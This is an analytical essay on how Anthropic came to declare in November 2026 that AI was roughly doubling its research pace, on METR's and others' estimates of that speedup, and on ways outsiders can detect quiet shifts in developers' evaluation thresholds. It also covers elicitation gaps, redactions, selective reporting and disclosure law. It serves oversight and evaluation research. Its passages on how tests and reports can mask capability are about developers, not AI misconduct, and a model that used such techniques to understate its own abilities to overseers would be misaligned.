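In the 10 November filing, Anthropic explained that it had based its decision on how fast it was progressing overall and on the abilities it expected later models to have. Its observations of current models were not the basis. Since April, the policy had allowed determinations based on expectations.

The August statement that research was "not yet" twice as fast described the present. But the central estimate of the speedup was just below two and models were improving quickly, so Anthropic could plausibly have expected to pass two soon. If it had given expectations as much weight in August as it did in November, it might have declared the threshold met three months earlier.

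The policy doesn't set a time limit for the expected doubling. Without one, a developer who believes that AI will eventually automate research would have met the condition from the start, because anyone with that belief expects a doubling at some point. A limit of one day would make expecting a doubling almost the same as observing one.

The choice of time limit can substantially change the effective threshold. If the speedup grows by 0.05 a month, a developer that looks three months ahead expects a doubling (a speedup of 2) once the speedup reaches 1.85, and one that looks a year ahead expects it at 1.4.

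Published estimates of the speedup rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), notes that Anthropic's late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more. A system card for one of its Haiku models put it at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. A company seeing these estimates would have good reason to expect the speedup to reach 2, although they rose partly because the later ones included more models.

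### One model or the whole company?

The November system card covers Mythos 5.2, while the filing covers Anthropic's progress as a whole. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both documents can be right. Mythos 5.2 might not have doubled the pace of progress by itself, even if Anthropic expected the pace to double with the help of later models.

The acceleration test works better for assessing the whole company than a single model. Researchers use several models, including unreleased ones, and the work they do with one model may affect progress only months later, when its successor is ready. If Anthropic assesses each release separately, it could keep answering "not met" while its overall progress doubles.

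Unreleased models affect the estimate too. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out the explanation that there was a single jump with the first Mythos model and no other change in the rate of progress. He writes that someone could argue for that explanation if they looked only at the public models.

The consistency argument has a weakness, though. The system card came out a day before the filing and applied the same threshold, so Anthropic must already have had nearly all the evidence for the filing when it published the card. Someone who read only the card would have learned that the newest model had not met the threshold, but not that the company was about to declare the threshold met. Anthropic could have avoided this confusion by stating in every system card whether the model had met the threshold and whether the company had.

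### Which baseline, and which index?

Whether progress has doubled in speed depends on what counts as the normal rate, and even small changes to that baseline matter. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, shows this with index data that Anthropic published in April. If the faster trend starts with Opus 4.5, the index's growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a 1.86-fold acceleration. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, the acceleration is 4.28-fold. The analysis attributes a gain of about eight points to the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and a jump that large has more effect on the trend when the period is shorter.

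Doubling a baseline of 15.5 points a year would require 31, about two more than the 28.8 that Anthropic measured. That gap is much smaller than the confidence interval for Mythos 5.1's September score, which was almost 11 points wide.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different sets of models. The data fitted quite well with a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. On this account, part of the apparent acceleration was a one-time step. METR thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone, but dprkay's version includes both.

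METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it assumed task difficulty was distributed, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include this uncertainty. When METR added models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

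The most serious challenge to the baseline comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. After METR's assessment, nostalgebraist pointed out there that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI agents doing research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic showed no such speedup until late 2025, so it may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

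If this is right, the slow period before October 2025 makes Anthropic's recent progress look more unusual than it is. The policy doesn't specify whether the "fastest rate of extended progress" refers to Anthropic's own models or to anyone's. By nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic is now improving only somewhat faster than OpenAI did after its speedup. If OpenAI's rate counts as progress without significant help from AI, Anthropic's rate is far below double the baseline.

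### How much of the speedup came from AI?

METR partly agreed with nostalgebraist about how the acceleration began. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people now try many more ideas because AI can implement them quickly, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

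More hiring is one of the causes that Anthropic's policy excludes. But automation only has to be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's estimate easily meets that requirement. The reasoning-model explanation matters more for the condition that the trend will probably accelerate further, because a company can catch up with a new training method only once, whereas better AI researchers could help build even better ones.

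The baseline may also depend on how much of the speedup comes from AI. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI provides 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times the old rate, so the actual rate is only about 1.67 times the rate without AI. To be double the rate without AI, progress would have to reach 2.4 times the old rate.

In August Anthropic seems to have compared the pace of its research with the pace it would have had without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as that. METR instead compared October's progress with an earlier period. The policy supports either comparison, since "the rate we'd expect" without AI could mean a forecast from the old trend or an estimate of today's progress with AI taken away. The forecast seems the better reading, because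 the other comparison would already exclude gains from hiring and extra computing, leaving little purpose for the policy's separate condition about causes.

Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is reasonable if METR's baseline is the right one and "about twice" is close enough to double. It is less convincing if the fastest earlier stretch was much faster than the average between March 2024 and October 2025. A stretch 20% faster than that average would reduce the index's acceleration from 1.9 to about 1.6.

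### Serious but not literal

Mowshowitz thought the doubling had been obvious before METR confirmed it. He also inferred that the redacted evidence was stronger than the published index. The Mythos 5.2 system card was published the same day as his review of METR's work. On that view, the card's finding was wrong or answered too narrow a question.

Writing as thezvi, he had made a related complaint about the August risk report, objecting that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his criticisms but left its conclusions unchanged. The same objection could be made to the system card, where Anthropic called its assessment uncertain but still concluded that the model had not met the threshold.

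Mowshowitz expects developers to take thresholds seriously but not literally, acting on how dangerous a model seems rather than on the exact wording. This fits the events of 2026 fairly well. In August the speedup might have passed two, but the risk seemed low and Anthropic decided it had not met the threshold. In November the best public estimate of the speedup was still 1.9, but Anthropic was more worried about what was coming and declared the threshold met.

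A more literal reading of the policy can also explain the difference, since the policy allows for expectations and the evidence for a doubling was stronger by November. Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to announce that it had crossed the threshold before its measurements required it to, although companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose risks early. A clearer test of Mowshowitz's theory would be a case where Anthropic found that it had not met the threshold despite estimates well above two.

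The non-literal approach is harder to defend for an early warning than for other thresholds, because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low, so that the developer has time to prepare. If Anthropic put less weight on the August estimate because the models didn't seem dangerous, that defeated part of the threshold's purpose. The harm was probably small this time, because Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion within three months.

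### What the determination changed

The determination brought in the measures that Anthropic had planned for this level, but did not require it to stop training or releasing models. The measures include running ambitious security research projects, checking its models' behaviour systematically, and keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats. Anthropic also plans to make its own staff better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

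Its recommendations for the industry, which it treats as a guide but does not promise to follow, are much more demanding. They call for a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal a model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Developers should also be able to show the same for malicious insiders, with controls that cover even the chief executive.

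Anthropic's clearest new obligation is to get a full external review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewer sees a version with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. METR had already reviewed the August report's section on automated research, but a full review has to cover every section. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a full review at any time, though Mowshowitz noted in August that it had not.

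Even the obligation to get a full review of the next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, depends on how Anthropic reads its policy. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses" the research threshold, but the November determination was explicitly not based on current models. On a very literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having any highly capable model, so the report might not need a full review. That would be a poor reading, because Anthropic also writes that the threshold is intended to reflect its definition of highly capable models.

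Anthropic's promise to delay development depends on the same term. If the company has developed or will "imminently develop" a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make that argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The November determination makes the condition about Anthropic's own models much easier to meet, but clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models is hard to get.

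Later evidence supported the determination. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results of METR's latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. If these trends continue, Anthropic will have to rely even more on expectations and judgement when deciding whether later models have met the threshold.

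## How can outsiders tell that a threshold has shifted?

Outsiders can't observe a company's effective threshold directly, but they can sometimes work out whether the company would have treated the same model differently a year earlier. This can take anything from an afternoon with two system cards to months of access to the company's models and staff.

### Comparing two system cards

The easiest method is to compare successive system cards. For each threshold, the reader notes which tests the developer ran, how many questions they contained, what score would have caused concern, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and how the developer worded its conclusion. The wording matters as much as the numbers. If a developer said last year that it had ruled out an ability, and says this year only that it found no strong evidence of it, the burden of proof may have switched even if every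 test is the same.

Changes in a test's format are easy to miss. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended asking for all the correct answers, which is much harder. A reader who compared only the test's name and the scores could mistake a change of format for a change in ability.

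Developers also differ in what they leave out of their reports. Google included confidence intervals for its Gemini 2.5 Pro virology results but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic included expert scores but no confidence intervals. Google's chart compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made it hard to see how capable it was. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six tests, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. This comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the experts had taken a harder format of the virology test than Gemini had.

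Even a single card can contain signs of a coming change. According to a thread wunan shared on LessWrong, all of Anthropic's AI research tests were close to saturation. Anyone who noticed this could expect different tests in a later card and save the old scores and cutoffs for comparison.

### Applying the old rule to the new model

If the old card contains a decision rule, an outsider can apply it to the new model's scores. Suppose a developer used to consider the threshold crossed when a model scored above 50 on any one of three tests, and now requires scores above 50 on two. A new model scores 62, 44 and 38. It crosses the threshold under the old rule but not under the new one, so the developer has made the threshold harder to cross, at least for this model.

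A threshold may have shifted even if a model gets the same result under both rules. A model that scores 20 on every test is below the line under either rule, so its result can't reveal a shift. An outsider can instead work out which combinations of scores lead to different results under the two rules. Here, those are the combinations with exactly one score above 50.

This method works only if the developer published its old rule and still runs the old tests. Anthropic's rule for its November 2025 staff survey was specific enough that outsiders could roughly apply it to the next survey. But by September 2026 the company had stopped running its old research tasks, so outsiders can't apply the cutoffs for those tasks to Mythos 5.1.

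### Running both tests on the same model

When a developer changes its test and its model at the same time, it is hard to tell which change affected the score. The solution is to run the old and new tests on one unchanged reference model, with the same prompts, tools and token budget, and compare how far the model's score is from the cutoff on each test.

Suppose the reference model scores 48 on the old test and 35 on the new one, and both cutoffs are 50. Its margin below the cutoff has grown from 2 points to 15, so the same model would now have to improve much more to trigger the threshold. If a point means the same on both tests, the developer would have to lower the new cutoff to 37 to keep the margin at 2.

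Points on different tests are rarely equivalent, so it helps to compare several models that have taken both. Suppose three models score 40, 56 and 72 on the old test and 29, 41 and 53 on the new one. Each extra point on the old test corresponds to 0.75 points on the new one. The old cutoff of 50 is therefore equivalent to 36.5 on the new test, and the new cutoff of 50 is equivalent to 68 on the old test. By keeping the same number, the developer has raised its cutoff by the equivalent of 18 points on the old test.

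This suggests that the developer has loosened its threshold, but doesn't prove it, because the tests may measure different abilities. Suppose the old test covers textbook facts about viruses and the new one covers the diagnosis of failed experiments. The reference model may do well on the facts but badly on diagnosis. If failed experiments stop most novices, the model was always further from the written threshold than its old score implied, and the margin of 15 is more accurate.

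Outsiders can compare how the models rank on the two tests. If the order is the same, as it is here, the tests probably measure similar abilities and the new one is just harder. Outsiders can also give both tests to human experts. If the experts' average also falls, say from 60 to 45, an unchanged cutoff is hard to justify. If they average 60 on both tests, the new test has probably exposed a specific weakness in the model.

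The difference could also be noise. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 7. Even if the tests were equally hard, a difference of 13 points or more would appear about 7% of the time.

OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, both scored 59% on the easier format of the virology test, according to Reed and colleagues. When SecureBio tested them on the harder format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. If a developer had set a cutoff of 60% for both formats, o3 would have gone from 1 point below the cutoff to 16 points below it. But the harder format was the better test, because it revealed a nine-point difference between the models. A developer that switched to it should have lowered the cutoff too, but could only have estimated the new one roughly, because the two versions also had slightly different questions.

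Developers can store old models and rerun them, but outsiders lose access when a company withdraws a model. A model with downloadable weights is therefore a better reference for outsiders. They also need the test questions or a developer willing to run its private tests on that model.

### Tracking the margin and repeating the test

A simpler method is to record how far each new model falls below the cutoff. Suppose four successive models fall short by 20, 12, 5 and then 14 points. Models usually improve, so the jump from 5 to 14 needs an explanation. The developer may have changed the test, raised the cutoff or elicited the model's abilities less well, or the new model may be worse at the task. Outsiders should also compare the margin with the standard error, because a five-point margin is reassuring if the standard error is 1 point but not if it is 5.

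An outside evaluator can also repeat the developer's test. If the evaluator gets a much higher score, as METR did with one of Anthropic's older models, the developer's elicitation was probably weak. Repeating the test over several releases can show whether the gap is growing. Suppose the evaluator scores 3 points higher than the developer one year and 12 points higher the next. If the evaluator's own methods work equally well in both years and the cutoff hasn't changed, the effective threshold has risen by about nine points.

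| Method | What must be public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare system cards | Tests, cutoffs, elicitation and conclusions in both cards | Developers may omit or relabel important details |
| Apply the old rule | The old rule and the new model's scores on the old tests | Different rules can agree about models far from the cutoff |
| Use a reference model | One unchanged model's scores on both tests, how testers ran them, and both cutoffs | The tests may measure different abilities |
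| Track the margin | Every model's score, cutoff and margin of error | A new model may really be worse at the task |
| Repeat the test outside | Both sets of scores and methods, though the questions can stay private | The evaluator may also elicit the model badly |

### How much do developers report?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would make many of these comparisons easier. It has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. The researchers developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. A developer gets one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it.

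The most useful criterion for detecting shifts is whether the developer reports which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether it chose them before running the test. In the standard's example of good reporting, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score calls for further testing. Readers could apply the same rule to the next model. Other criteria cover the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the number of questions, and what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

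But no criterion requires developers to list what they have changed since their last report. The standard covers only benchmarks, so it leaves out the uplift studies and expert judgements that have become more important in recent decisions. It also rates the reporting rather than the testing, so a developer can get full marks for describing a bad test clearly.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, all written before the standard existed. Even for its best-documented test, each developer missed many of the applicable criteria. The reports at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 criteria (OpenAI's o3), 11 of 23 (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4), and 5 of 19 (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues compared across the reports, 16 were at least partly satisfied by one or more of the companies, so the companies could have improved considerably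 by copying each other.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. For example, no developer fully described its elicitation or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. These are among the details outsiders most need. Anthropic published cutoffs for individual tests but did not explain which combination of results would have changed its overall judgement.

Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, but their sample is too old and small to show how good reporting is in late 2026. Anthropic has since published a useful reference point for one of its AI research tests, 85% on CoBench, although this is outside the standard's scope.

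Developers have good reasons to keep some details of weapons tests private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends publishing the main findings but sharing in-depth methods and detailed analysis only within trusted networks. That could leave the public unable to check whether elicitation has changed. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent organisation, which then publishes a statement about them. The statement could also cover changes, for example by confirming that the token budget was at least as large as in the previous tests.

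### Does a change of tests trigger legal disclosure?

Developers usually don't have to tell the public when they change only a test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks that explain how they define and assess their capability thresholds. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify any "material modification" to its framework. But replacing a test doesn't modify the framework unless the framework specifies that test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all leave the choice of tests largely open, so they can normally replace one without triggering this requirement.

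Developers have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because a company that writes its tests and cutoffs into its framework might have to justify important changes to them publicly.

Readers may still learn about a new test when the developer releases a model. By then, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. But the law doesn't require a comparison with the previous model's tests, and a short summary might omit the cutoffs and token budgets. For models used inside the company, the developer sends summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

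The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that deliberately cut its token budget and then claimed to have used the same methods as before could therefore violate this rule. It would be harder to make a case against a developer that never mentioned its budget.

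*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers state the maximum probability and severity of harm they will accept, because a fixed limit would make it easier to see when they weaken their standards. The paper compared 12 developers' frameworks with risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every developer scored below 25% on defining such a limit. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, but the paper notes that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework.

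New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought it closer to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must review their frameworks every year and justify material changes. They must publish those changes within 30 days, as in California, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Changing only the tests therefore doesn't appear to trigger this requirement either. But New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act and could plausibly use it to ask developers which tests they have changed.

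Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that developers in the EU disclose comparable information directly to regulators, unlike under California's approach. Developers that sign the EU code of practice give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. If the framework stays the same, the code doesn't require a changelog entry for a new test or a wider elicitation gap. Regulators may be able to spot such a change by comparing the information they receive, but the public can't check the regulators' work without the same information.

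### What can outside evaluators see and publish?

METR's access to company information has grown since 2025. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what would be hidden from the public. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

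In March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, again after reading an unredacted version. It reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions separately and explained how its reviews differed. Separate reviews help outsiders detect shifts, because a company that improves its report after criticism could otherwise leave readers with only the corrected version.

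METR also ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over METR's public report.

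METR's later work at Anthropic was more intensive. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where information is missing.

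In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI made its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreed scope of each evaluator's work could matter more than the redactions, because an evaluator whose scope excludes biology, for example, may never learn that a biology test has changed. A delayed warning could also arrive after launch, too late to affect the decision to release the model.

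Specialist evaluators can also build their own records. SecureBio has tested several models before release and has published some of its reports independently of the developers, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If such an evaluator keeps its methods stable, readers can compare models even after a developer replaces its tests.

### What redactions hide

Mowshowitz notes that the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. Readers who disagree with METR about those bottlenecks therefore cannot check its reasoning. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had allowed the investigation but suggested that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

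Redactions make margins especially hard to track. Brinsa recounts that readers of Anthropic's August report had to wait for METR's review to learn that one indicator put the speedup at 1.97. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's assessment were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a good reason to hide training methods, but a single estimate of the speedup reveals much less about how to achieve it. Anthropic also let METR publish the 1.97 figure in November, which suggests it wasn't especially sensitive.

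A developer can also leave evidence out, which is harder to notice than a redaction. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February report, but the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR said in its updated review that it had not assessed whether leaving out this information was appropriate.

California's law provides a partial safeguard. Developers who redact documents required by the law must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as confidentiality allows, and must keep the redacted information for five years. Investigators with access to the unredacted documents could therefore compare the evidence behind two decisions years later.

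### False alarms

A harder test often looks like a weaker standard. Suppose every recent model scores 98 on the old test, and the developer replaces it with one on which the same models score between 40 and 70. The new test can show differences between models that the old one couldn't, and the developer may have lowered the cutoff to match. But an outsider who sees the lower scores might conclude that the developer was trying to make its models look safer.

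A higher cutoff can also be a false alarm, if the developer raised it only because better elicitation had narrowed the gap.

Measured uplift can also fall from one system card to the next because the second study used different participants, baselines or grading. Gupta and colleagues recommend fixing the criteria and baselines in advance, which would make it easier to tell a real change from a difference in study design.

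Outsiders can also find false patterns by looking at too many tests. If they check 20 independent tests for suspicious changes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Outsiders should therefore decide which tests and changes matter before they look at the results, as they would want a developer to do.

Finally, a developer can look worse because it has become more open. A company that starts publishing its token budgets will reveal compromises that readers didn't know about. If critics treat every newly disclosed weakness as a new weakness, they give companies a reason to publish less.

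### Shifts that leave no trace

Some shifts never appear in a published document. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, covers one way this could happen. It includes questions about whether developers tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and whether the published scores come from the version they released.

Unreported results matter even if nobody changes a score. Suppose a developer tests four nearly identical versions of a model, with an average score of 50 and a standard error of 5, and publishes only the lowest result. That result will be about 45 on average. If the cutoff is 50, the model will usually appear safely below it, and outsiders comparing system cards wouldn't see the other three results.

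The published tests and cutoffs would stay the same if a company changed how its staff interpret a vague term, or how much time testers get, without announcing it. If the threshold has shifted because people outside the company have found better elicitation methods, an outside evaluator could detect this by retesting an old model with newer tools.

*Evaluation Cards* mentions a technique that would help with some of these problems. Before testing, the developer writes a plan listing its tests, cutoffs and decision rule, and publishes a hash of it, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Even a small edit to the plan would produce a different string. The developer can keep the plan itself secret. After the decision, an auditor reads the plan and recalculates the hash to confirm that the plan hasn't changed since the hash was published.

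This would make it much harder for a developer to rewrite its rule after seeing a score. But it wouldn't show whether the developer had run tests outside the plan. To find those, an auditor would need a log of every test and a way to check that none were missing, such as comparing the log with the developer's computing records.
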